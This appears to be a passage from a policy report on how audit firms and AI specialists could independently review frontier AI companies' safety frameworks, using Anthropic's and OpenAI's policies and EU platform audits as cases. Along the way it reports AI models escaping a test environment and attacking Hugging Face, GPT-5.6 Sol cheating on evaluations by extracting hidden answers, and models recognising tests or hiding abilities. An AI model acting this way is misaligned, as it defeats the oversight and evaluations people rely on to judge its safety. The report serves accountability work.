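The easiest method Homewood and colleagues describe is to grade compliance with the framework's text as written. The reviewer takes a promise, such as seeking internal and external feedback on a report about a model's capabilities, and marks it as a pass or a fail. A finer scale could run from "compliant" through "partially compliant" to "noncompliant". The reviewer doesn't have to design anything first, and readers can match each grade to a sentence in the policy. But readers can't see from the grade how the reviewer interpreted that sentence. One reviewer might accept a single email to an outside professor as external feedback, while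 another might expect written comments from several experts. The company also learns little from the grade about what to fix.

A control framework takes more preparation. Before the review, the company or a firm it hires writes down the objective behind each commitment, identifies the company's existing controls and designs any that are missing. The company then puts the new controls into operation. The reviewer tests a random selection and records any deviations. In Homewood and colleagues' example, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after the company deploys the model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The table lists their five controls, each of which the reviewer marks "yes" or "no". The second column, added for this report, gives one thing that a "yes" would leave unknown.

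| Control | What a "yes" leaves unknown |
|---|---|
| Two team members are designated safety-case monitors | Whether they have time to do the job |
| The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents | Whether engineers followed it in the last incident |
| Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback | Whether safety complaints reach the monitors |
| Staff review the threat model, an account of how harm could occur, every quarter | Whether they considered new evidence |
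| Staff hold a meeting on the safety case after each release | Whether anyone corrected the safety case |

Controls are easier for staff to follow than a vague promise, and when a control fails, the company has something specific to repair. Auditors have also long used this method in finance and technology. However, the company has to pay fees for designing the framework and spend staff time running it, and it loses some flexibility when a new risk appears. A company that rewrites its policy several times a year may have to revise its controls each time.

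The third method grades how well developed a process is, using a maturity scale that describes the process at each level. The company sets a target level, often the third of five. Homewood and colleagues adapt a general scale from the Institute of Internal Auditors for a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds.

| Level | What the company's forecasting looks like |
|---|---|
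| 1. Reactive | The company makes few forecasts or none |
| 2. Repeatable | It describes its process, repeats its forecasts on a regular cycle and gives them some weight in decisions |
| 3. Defined and managed | It follows a full process consistently, considers abilities that may emerge unexpectedly and uses the forecasts in all its decisions on preparedness |
| 4. Sustained | It seeks outside feedback regularly, tracks how accurate its forecasters are and updates forecasts on new information |
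| 5. Optimized | It consistently matches the best human forecasters, and a reviewer can recalculate its accuracy scores |

This scale captures differences in quality that a yes-or-no control misses. It is also expensive to build, and a company required to keep improving its processes has to keep spending. Its main weakness is that a good process can produce bad results. In the forecasting example, accuracy tracking first appears at level 4, so a company could reach the usual target of level 3 with forecasts that were consistently wrong.

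Forecast accuracy is fairly easy to measure. Homewood and colleagues mention the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a company gives a 10% chance that its next model will cross a threshold, and the model crosses it, the score is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. A perfect score is 0, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

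Homewood and colleagues recommend grading the text in their minimalist approach, using a light control framework in the more ambitious one, and using a comprehensive control framework in the fullest. None of the three uses a maturity scale, which companies rarely apply to compliance. A light control framework seems the best choice for a first joint review, because the two firms must agree on specific tests but don't need a year of preparation. The firms could add a maturity scale for the few commitments, such as forecasting, where doing the work badly is almost as unhelpful as not doing it.

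### Are the criteria suitable?

Under ISAE 3000, an accountant must decide whether the criteria are suitable before accepting an assurance engagement, even if the client has supplied a list of tests. Suitable criteria have five characteristics. Relevant criteria help the report's users make decisions. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably change those decisions. Reliable criteria let different reviewers reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Neutral criteria are free from bias, and understandable criteria produce results that users can follow. The AICPA's standards similarly require relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness.

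One sentence in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy shows how much work these requirements can involve. Anthropic promises that each Risk Report will document capability and alignment evaluations "for each in-scope model", their results and, "as appropriate", other evidence Anthropic considered. In-scope models include every model publicly available on the report's coverage date, as well as internal models that, in Anthropic's judgment, could pose certain risks significantly greater than those of models in earlier reports.

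The sentence is relevant, since anyone relying on the report will want to know whether Anthropic tested its models and what it found.

It is less complete, because the sentence does not specify which dangers the evaluations must address. A reviewer can fill that gap from elsewhere in the policy, which requires each report to cover at least four: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of these weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The sentence also does not specify how thoroughly testers must try to draw out a model's abilities, and that gap is harder to fill. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, similarly argues that the framework's sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance and that the framework therefore does not commit OpenAI to much.

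The commitment is only partly reliable as a test. Two reviewers would probably agree on whether a result appears in the report, but they might disagree about what other evidence was "appropriate". They could also disagree about how to treat missing results, because Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together if it can justify the grouping. The criteria should therefore accept a written justification for the grouping in place of a separate result for each model.

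The commitment is weakest on neutrality. Anthropic decides which internal models are in scope, so it could leave out a worrying one by judging that its risks were not significantly greater. A reviewer who accepted that judgment unchecked would be letting Anthropic set the limits of its own test. The remedy is to have someone outside Anthropic check the judgment.

Understandability is easier to fix. Directors and officials need definitions of "in-scope" and "alignment evaluation", and the reviewer can include these in the report.

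After these repairs, the criterion might read: for every in-scope model, the report gives a result for each of the four dangers or explains why a similar model's result is enough, and the results reflect what the model can do. The first half stays close to Anthropic's text. The second half comes from the objective, because readers gain little from a documented test that missed the model's abilities. It also has some basis in the policy, since Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but Anthropic has not promised to meet any particular standard of testing.

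### A finished test sheet

The sheet below is an illustration that neither Anthropic nor any audit firm has approved. Its last column shows whether each test follows from the policy or was added to serve the objective. The reviewer should report an exception to an added test as a weakness, not a breach of the policy, because the company never committed to what that test requires.

| Test | Evidence | Exception | Who writes it | Basis |
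|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the report with the list of models in scope on the coverage date | Deployment records; Anthropic's decisions on scope | An in-scope model is missing | General firm | Policy |
| Check that the report came out within 30 days of the coverage date | The report; publication record | It came out later | General firm | Policy |
| Trace each published result to the original log | Evaluation logs | The two do not match | General firm | Policy |
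| Check that the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approved the report after the results were in | Dated approvals and results | An approval is missing or came before a result | General firm | Policy |
| For each model and danger, find a result or a justification for grouping | The report; notes on similar models | Neither exists, or the models differ too much to group | Both | Policy |
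| Match the version tested to the version deployed | Version identifiers; change records | A difference could alter the result and the report does not mention it | Both | Added |
| Look for evaluations that Anthropic ran but left out | Full record of test runs | An omitted result would change a reader's view of the risk | Both | Added |
| Check decisions to leave internal models out of scope | Capability comparisons | An excluded model clearly posed greater risks | AI specialist | Added |
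| Judge whether the testers drew out the model's full ability | Test methods; transcripts; a rerun | A stronger standard method changes the conclusion about a threshold | AI specialist | Added |
| Judge whether the model recognised the test or held back | Transcripts; tests in more realistic settings | The report does not disclose signs of either | AI specialist | Added |

The general assurance firm can write the first four tests because they depend on approvals, dates and records. The second only requires counting days. METR's review of the August report assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July. If that was the coverage date, Anthropic had until 14 August to publish.

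The shared tests combine a question of fact with a technical judgment. For the version check, the accountant checks whether the two identifiers differ, and the specialist judges whether any difference matters. The two firms should write these tests together and state which firm decides each part.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this split in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They find that checking a model's behaviour requires scarce AI safety specialists, whereas established audit methods work well for governance, such as decision rights and escalation. Access controls, logging and monitoring fall in between, with much of the work suited to conventional IT auditors. These judgments concern internal audit, but external reviewers should need much the same skills. Gomez and colleagues also expect conclusions about models to go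 out of date fastest, because models and methods of attacking them keep changing. The specialist's tests may therefore need repeating after a major release, even if the accountant's can wait until the next annual review.

Anthropic has already had the kinds of failure this sheet is meant to catch. In 2024 it reviewed its compliance with the first version of its policy and found four lapses, which its page about the policy still lists (Anthropic, 2026). One set of evaluations finished three days late, which an accountant could have found from the dates. Anthropic had also replaced the test tasks named in the policy. Records would show the change, but a specialist would have to judge whether the new tasks were as demanding. The other two were more technical. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, and those in one area were not designed to establish a sixfold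 safety margin that the policy mentioned. An accountant working alone would probably have missed both unless an internal document disclosed them. Anthropic assessed its own lapses and concluded that all four posed minimal risk.

Every test on the sheet that the specialist writes alone is an added one. Under a strict reading of Anthropic's sentence, the specialist would do little more than help judge how the company grouped its models. The company's current promise of outside review would also leave the specialist little to do. About once a year, the company will commission a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's "main procedural commitments", with a focus on procedure and not on substantive outcomes. A general assurance firm could do most of that alone. Whether a joint review is worth its extra cost therefore depends heavily on whether the company agrees to the added tests,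 and the board should settle that before it hires anyone.

### When a control passes and its objective fails

Suppose a company promises to test each model for dangerous biological knowledge before release, and treats a score of 20% on a set of difficult laboratory questions as a warning sign. The testers give the model one attempt at each question, and it scores 5%. They finish on time, the responsible officer signs the result, and the company releases the model. The control passes, and every document the accountant asks for is in order.

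A user could ask the same question ten times, though they would need some way to recognise the correct answer. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one correct answer would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which is twice the warning level. The true figure would probably be lower, because a model that fails a question once often fails it again for the same reason. But the company cannot know how much lower without testing repeated attempts, which its control did not require.

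Some of Anthropic's 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered it unlikely that its tests had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities.

More capable models could also make an evaluation misleading even when it goes as planned. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise evaluations more often, than the company believes. A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual or hide what it can do.

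A company can also fail a control but come closer to meeting the objective behind it. This may have happened in 2024, when Anthropic broke its rule on timing by running evaluations late. The company says its teams used the extra days to draw out the model's abilities more fully. A reviewer should therefore give separate results for the control and the objective. Excusing the delay because the tests improved would have taught the company that its deadlines were optional, while reporting only the missed deadline would have made better testing look like a safety failure.

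Adding controls does not necessarily help. The company in the biological example could add a second signature, a checklist and a meeting, and its score would still be 5%. It needs a control on the quality of the test, such as a minimum number of attempts per question or a rerun by people who did not design the original. Only a specialist is likely to know which would make a difference.

### Who should write the criteria

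The company usually writes the first draft of the test, because it made the promises and knows its own processes. It also has the strongest reason to choose tests it can pass. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) in its protections against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or exceed the combined abilities of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic would judge success by whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed the goal on 6 October after comparing its automated system with bounties for its biological weapons protections.

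Anthropic may well have met this goal, which was an aspiration rather than a duty, but it wrote the goal, chose the measure and announced the result itself. An outside reviewer would have wanted "more substantial" defined before the comparison began, and would have checked how the company dealt with chemical weapons.

A company can also change the criteria after missing them. After the late evaluations in 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Its stated reason, to avoid rushed and lower-quality testing, was sensible, but a reviewer comparing one year with the next would have to explain that part of any improvement came from the looser deadline.

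A general assurance firm is better placed than a specialist to write tests that two people would score the same way, but it may prefer what it can document. A test sheet written by accountants alone could easily have twenty tests on meeting minutes and approvals and one on biology. A specialist would probably correct that, but might favour its own methods or demand a standard of evidence that no developer can yet meet. Because so few specialists are available, there may be nobody else to challenge its choice.

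Standards bodies are the most neutral option, since the same criteria would apply to every developer and rivals could comment on them. Under ISAE 3000, a reviewer can also presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a recognised expert body that follows an open process, unless there are signs to the contrary. Criteria written for a single engagement do not get that presumption.

The drawback is that standards bodies write criteria slowly, while safety policies can change quickly. At the end of October, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* reported the AICPA's draft update to its existing SOC 2 criteria, on which the public has about eleven weeks to comment. Anthropic put three versions of its safety policy into effect in the ten weeks between 29 April and 8 July. A standards body could still write criteria for things that change slowly, such as keeping evaluation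 records or documenting who approved a release.

For the first reviews, it is probably best to divide the drafting. The company lists its commitments and existing controls, the general firm writes the tests of records, and the specialist writes the technical tests. The lead reviewer then decides whether the full set is suitable, and the board agrees to it before the review begins. The criteria should also be available to everyone who will rely on the report, as ISAE 3000 requires, so that readers can tell how hard the tests were.

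### Reviewers that test their own controls

Writing a test and designing a control are different jobs, although the same people often have the skills for both. A reviewer that decides to compare approval dates with release dates is doing normal audit work, but if it also designs the approval process and later reports that the process is effective, it is checking its own work. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a professional services firm could help a company prepare its control framework. That firm should not then review the same controls.

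A reviewer that assesses its own work is more credible on some questions than others. An audit firm that designed a rule requiring two people to monitor each safety case can still check fairly objectively whether the company appointed them. Its judgment of whether two monitors are enough is much less credible, because a negative answer would mean admitting that its own advice was poor. A specialist faces the same difficulty if it designs a developer's biological evaluation and later has to decide whether the evaluation drew out the model's full ability.

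In a joint review, each firm can assess some of the controls the other designed. But an audit firm cannot judge a biological evaluation in the specialist's place, so the company would need a second specialist to do that.

A safer rule would let reviewers identify a gap but require them to leave the company to fill it. Homewood and colleagues would have reviewers point out which commitments need to be made more concrete after a review is complete. For example, a reviewer could report that a company cannot check whether its testers tried hard enough. The company, or an adviser unconnected to the reviewer, would then design the missing control. The IESBA's code similarly bars firms from taking on management's responsibilities for the subject of an assurance engagement.

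This rule will be hard to keep because the White House Accord's deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before its deadline for setting minimum control standards. During January, a company that has just hired an expert but hasn't finished its standards will be tempted to ask the expert to write them. The contract should forbid this or require a different firm to test whatever the expert designs.

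## Commitments that resist testing

Some commitments are hard to test even with careful drafting. The company may have kept the decision for itself, nobody may know how to measure what it promised, or the text may change before the review ends. Version 2 of OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), contains examples of most of these difficulties and was at issue in two disputes during 2026.

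### Why some promises escape a test

Discretionary wording is the easiest problem to spot. OpenAI's safety advisory group (SAG) "may opt" to get an independent expert's opinion on the evidence it receives, so it complies whether or not it gets one. OpenAI also promises to work with outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible". A reviewer can check whether someone made that decision and recorded the reasons, but has no standard for judging whether the decision was right.

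OpenAI's central duty under its Preparedness Framework is to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judges what is sufficient, and OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's advice. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that the text does not commit OpenAI to any particular precaution. That is a harsh reading, since the framework uses the word "must", but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the standard.

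Other promises depend on thresholds too vaguely defined to measure. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many". The threshold also covers a model that can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

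This wording mattered in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed that, read plainly, the definition was met, but noted that "all severity levels" might require something worse than the attack involved, such as an exploit that gives deep control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the threshold.

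OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Neither threshold helps much with testing, because a reviewer cannot observe a future disaster and has to judge whether the model is capable of causing one.

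Developers can also change their thresholds and tests. Anthropic changed two of its capability thresholds between risk reports in 2026. OpenAI sets what it calls indicative thresholds, which are scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold, but it regularly changes the tests that produce those scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published in February with the coding model of that name, describes an exercise in which models attack a simulated computer network. OpenAI added four scenarios for this release and repaired an older one. An earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed 8 of the resulting 15 scenarios (53%). Without the four additions, it passed 8 of 11 (73%). A pass mark of 60% would therefore have failed the model with the new scenarios included and passed it without them. OpenAI had good reason to make the exercise harder as models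 improved, but a reviewer needs to know which scenarios and pass mark applied before the results came in.

Some promises are difficult to check because they depend on what competitors do. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim. A reviewer can easily find the public acknowledgement, but comparing the safeguards would require evidence from inside the competitor, which has no reason to provide it. A firm that reviewed both companies might know how the safeguards compare, but its duty of confidentiality would stop it from using one client's information in the other's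 review.

Competitors can affect the result even if OpenAI never uses this clause. When SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. A competitor's careless release could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient without triggering the duty to announce a change.

Finally, a company can rewrite its framework during a review. Reviewers can handle ordinary revisions by applying the version in force on each date, but this doesn't address a revision that removes a duty just as it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI calls its framework "a living document" and expects to update it before any model reaches the Critical level. The promised halt to development lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards, so publishing a new version could end it. OpenAI would still have a separate duty to maintain sufficient safeguards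 during development, but reviewers would again have to judge what is sufficient. If a revision removes a duty during a review, the reviewer should report the change and what the result would have been under the old text.

### When the measurement itself is undecided

Even a precise threshold is of little use if competent people cannot agree on the measurement. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model it had tested with the same software. It counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends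 almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, with those attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The highest estimate equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

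Suppose a framework required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 100 hours. Under METR's standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold, since even the top of its interval is 40 hours. If METR counted cheating as success, the model would be far above the threshold. If METR discarded the cheating attempts, the best estimate would be below the threshold, but the interval would range from less than two working days to more than five working years.

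If the framework had named METR's standard method in advance, the reviewer could report that the model was below the threshold and the company owed no extra safeguards. That finding would be correct on compliance but might not reassure anyone, because a model that can break into its own test has shown some skill, and the standard method counts the break-in as a failure. If the framework named no method, a reviewer who chose one after seeing the figures would be choosing the result. Averaging the figures would not help, because each measures something different. The reviewer should report that the evidence does not settle whether the model crossed the threshold, then examine how the company dealt with the uncertainty.

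A company can make its response to uncertainty testable. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level for cybersecurity, but treated the model as High because the company could not rule this out. If a framework required the same treatment for the 100-hour threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol would need the extra safeguards, and a reviewer could check whether the company had applied them.

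METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. It therefore did not believe the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That threshold requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a jump of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. METR's reasoning is persuasive if a model is far from such a high threshold, but would be much less useful if the model were close to it.

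A lead reviewer would also have to consider where the evidence came from. OpenAI supplied the other benchmark scores and had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR states that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but it also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An audit firm therefore could not simply adopt METR's conclusion as its own.

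Models can distort a measurement without cheating. In August, the AI lab Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who they think is asking. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models tended to give more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI labs. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised someone, which makes the change harder to detect. Two reviewers could therefore run the same test, get slightly different results and not know why.

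### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of models at this level. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model used by OpenAI's staff from deceiving them, sabotaging research or escaping control.

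The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group also alleged that OpenAI had breached SB 53, a California law that has required large AI developers since January to follow their published frameworks.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required because they apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said that proxy tests and the judgement of its experts, including SAG, indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law.

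The wording gives each side some support. The framework sets out its requirements in a table, where the column explaining the risk contains the phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" but the column listing the safeguards does not mention autonomy. A reader who looks for duties in the safeguards column will conclude that High cyber capability is enough to trigger them, while one who interprets the safeguards using the explanation of the risk may agree with OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, took the stricter view but qualified it with "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

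OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that autonomy did not matter. It promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. But it published this clarification with the model, so outsiders could not see the narrower rule before OpenAI relied on it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

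Even on OpenAI's interpretation, a reviewer would have trouble confirming that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because OpenAI, by its own admission, had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability. The other evidence in the system card is mixed. A US government testing centre saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, but the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of multi-stage attacks.

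OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in two areas. It applied the safeguards for cybersecurity because it could not rule out High capability, but it did not apply them for autonomy because it had no evidence of the ability. This is not a breach in itself, since the framework does not require the same caution in both cases. But the choice mattered because OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and would not have been adequate for a formal report on these safeguards.

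A joint review could have separated the questions. The audit firm would have used emails, training material and minutes of SAG's meetings to establish what OpenAI's staff thought the rule meant before the release. The AI specialist would have judged whether the proxy tests could support a conclusion about autonomy. If the records showed no settled interpretation, the reviewers could have reported both readings, neither of which supports a clean pass. On the stricter reading, if the internal use was large-scale, OpenAI deployed the model without safeguards that its framework required. On OpenAI's reading, compliance depends on whether the model had an ability that OpenAI could not measure reliably.

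California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so no official decision on the wording is known. The question came up again after the attack on Hugging Face, during which the models reportedly operated on their own for days. Nolan reports that the Midas Project's founder then said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

### How auditors handled broad duties in Europe

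The closest precedent for this kind of work is Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether they comply with the Act. Articles 34 and 35 are among the hardest parts to audit. They require a platform to identify, assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, including risks to fundamental rights, civic discourse and public health. There were no settled benchmarks for these duties when 19 services published their first audit reports in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits, so the reports are good evidence of how Big Four firms handle vague duties.

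Auditors mostly turned these duties into checks on process. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports and found that auditors checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment, whether it had linked the risks to mitigations, and whether its paperwork broadly matched the law's formal requirements. Platforms must also assess risks before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. In at least three audits, including EY's of Google Search, the auditor recommended a clearer policy on when to do this. None of the three defined "critical", so they could not find that a platform should have carried out an assessment before a particular launch.

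The platforms wrote many of the benchmarks themselves. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, examined most of the reports and found that EY's criteria for Facebook repeated the law's text, sometimes followed by "Management's definition" of a term. Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours. It defined "frequently" breaking the rules as seven infringements in a year, which Holznagel considered surprisingly lenient. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions insufficient.

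This is partly because EU rules on these audits tell auditors to draw on information that includes the platform's own benchmarks. Holznagel thinks auditors may borrow a platform's metrics but must interpret the law for themselves, since otherwise they test only whether the platform obeyed its own version of the law. A company writes the promises in its own safety framework, so its view of what they mean deserves more weight than Meta's view of a statute. But outsiders rely on the published words, so a company's definition should count only if the company wrote it down before the conduct under review and the text can reasonably support it.

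Auditors declined to give an opinion on the main duties in Articles 34 and 35 for four of the 19 services: AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The European Commission was investigating all four, so the public got no audit opinion on the duties that most concerned the regulator. The auditors reasoned that the Commission might have important evidence they had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this approach. For Facebook, EY skipped 14 provisions in total. Holznagel finds no legal justification for these gaps, and Albert suspects that auditors were worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

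The Big Four reports also contained a broader exclusion. EY gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, and Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. The equivalent in a review of a safety framework would be giving no opinion on how the model behaves. A joint review should not need that exclusion, because the specialist is there to test the model.

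FTI Consulting, which audited X, was more willing to judge. Although the Commission was already investigating X, FTI gave conclusions, including the only negative ones on Articles 34 and 35. To decide whether X's terms of service were clear, it applied readability tests and disclosed the benchmark. The negative results do not prove that FTI was a better auditor, because X may have complied less than other platforms. But FTI's readability tests show that an auditor can choose a reasonable measure for a vague word without waiting for a regulator. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on duties under investigation.

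The auditors' overall opinions look much harsher than their treatment of systemic risk. Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports negative overall opinions for 18 of the 19 services in the first year. In the second year, 19 of 23 services received negative opinions, one received a positive opinion, one received a positive opinion with comments, and two had not published their reports, according to Compact (2026). A single failed obligation can apparently make the overall opinion negative, so these totals show little about how auditors handled the vaguest duties.

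KPMG (2026), which carries out these audits itself, found that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the two years, while positive opinions with comments fell from 17% to 15% and negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. These figures must count opinions on individual obligations, given how many services failed overall. They add up to 100% each year, so they seem to leave out obligations on which auditors gave no opinion. If so, the figures would improve whenever a negative opinion was replaced by no opinion, as happened when X changed auditors.

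### Rewriting, declining to conclude or judging the risk

Companies could make their commitments less vague by turning optional clauses into if-then rules, as Homewood and colleagues suggest. The company would name the conditions that trigger an action, so a reviewer could check whether those conditions arose and what the company did next. The rewrites below are illustrations, not OpenAI's wording.

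| Promise in the Preparedness Framework | Possible if-then rule | What a reviewer still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| SAG may seek an independent expert opinion | If SAG's members disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, SAG obtains a written outside opinion before it advises | Whether members hid a disagreement to avoid the delay |
| Misalignment safeguards apply to High cyber models used internally on a large scale | If a model is High for cyber and named tests cannot rule out long-range autonomy, the safeguards are in place before more than 100 staff use it | Whether the named tests are good enough |
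| OpenAI may adjust safeguards after a competitor's release | If OpenAI plans to lower a safeguard for this reason, it publishes its evidence 30 days earlier | Whether the competitor has safeguards it keeps secret |
| OpenAI expects to update the framework | If a new version weakens a duty, the old duty still applies to models already in testing | Whether the new version is adequate |

These rules would have narrowed the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex to the quality of the tests, but they cannot replace all judgement. No list of conditions can fully define "sufficiently minimize", because the safeguards a model needs depend on what it can do and who can use it.

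If the text of a commitment remains vague, a reviewer can report that it cannot determine compliance, which is more honest than passing a company on a promise that nothing it did could break. But the European audits show that reviewers may withhold conclusions where people most need them. Withholding conclusions could also reward vagueness, since a company that promised nothing definite would never fail. The report should therefore list each commitment the reviewer could not assess and explain why. Unclear wording and missing records are the company's responsibility, and a reviewer could treat them as weaknesses if the company has not fixed them a year later, whereas an unsettled measurement, such as the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, may be nobody's fault.

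The reviewer could also move to an adequacy review. This is hard to avoid for "sufficiently minimize", because a reviewer cannot test the promise without deciding how much risk is too much. An adequacy review makes better use of the specialist's knowledge and makes it harder for a company to use the wording of its promise as an excuse. But with no agreed level of acceptable risk, the company could reasonably complain that the reviewer had replaced its promise with a personal opinion. A favourable judgement on risk could also hide a breach. GPT-5.3-Codex may have been safe enough for OpenAI's staff to use even if the framework required safeguards that OpenAI did not have.

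Developers have a serious objection to precise rules, because such rules go out of date quickly. METR's tasks could no longer measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably, and OpenAI revised its cyber tests several times in less than a year. A framework that tied a duty to one score on one test might soon require costly safeguards for harmless models or none for dangerous ones. OpenAI warns that excelling in all three of its main cyber tests is necessary but not sufficient for a model to count as High.

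Precise rules may also encourage companies to do the minimum. If a rule applies when more than 100 employees use a model, a manager can stop at 99. The European audits contain an example of compliance in form. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer recommendations that are not based on profiling. According to Holznagel, Facebook and Instagram offered this option in a "non-sticky" form, which campaigners considered a failure to comply in substance, and EY did not mention it as a problem. However, vague wording would not have prevented this. EY had not set out what an effective choice required, so it had no standard to judge the platforms by.

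A company can reduce both problems by stating its decisions precisely and leaving more room to change its tests. The framework could require it to apply safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and to name the tests and pass marks in a separate document before testing starts. The company could then replace an outdated test without rewriting the commitment, as long as it published the reason and did not apply the change to a model whose results it had already seen.

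## Gathering the evidence and deciding who examines what

After agreeing on the tests, the two firms need evidence, and nearly all of it is inside the company. Seeing more of it can make their conclusion firmer, but it also increases the damage a leak could do. Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's possible sources into four tiers (structural, procedural, operational and technical) and rate how confidential each source is. They match only the structural tier to a type of firm, so the other pairings below are inferences from what each firm does well.

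### Four tiers of information

A company might promise to test whether each new model could help someone with biological weapons, and to have a safety committee consider the results before release.

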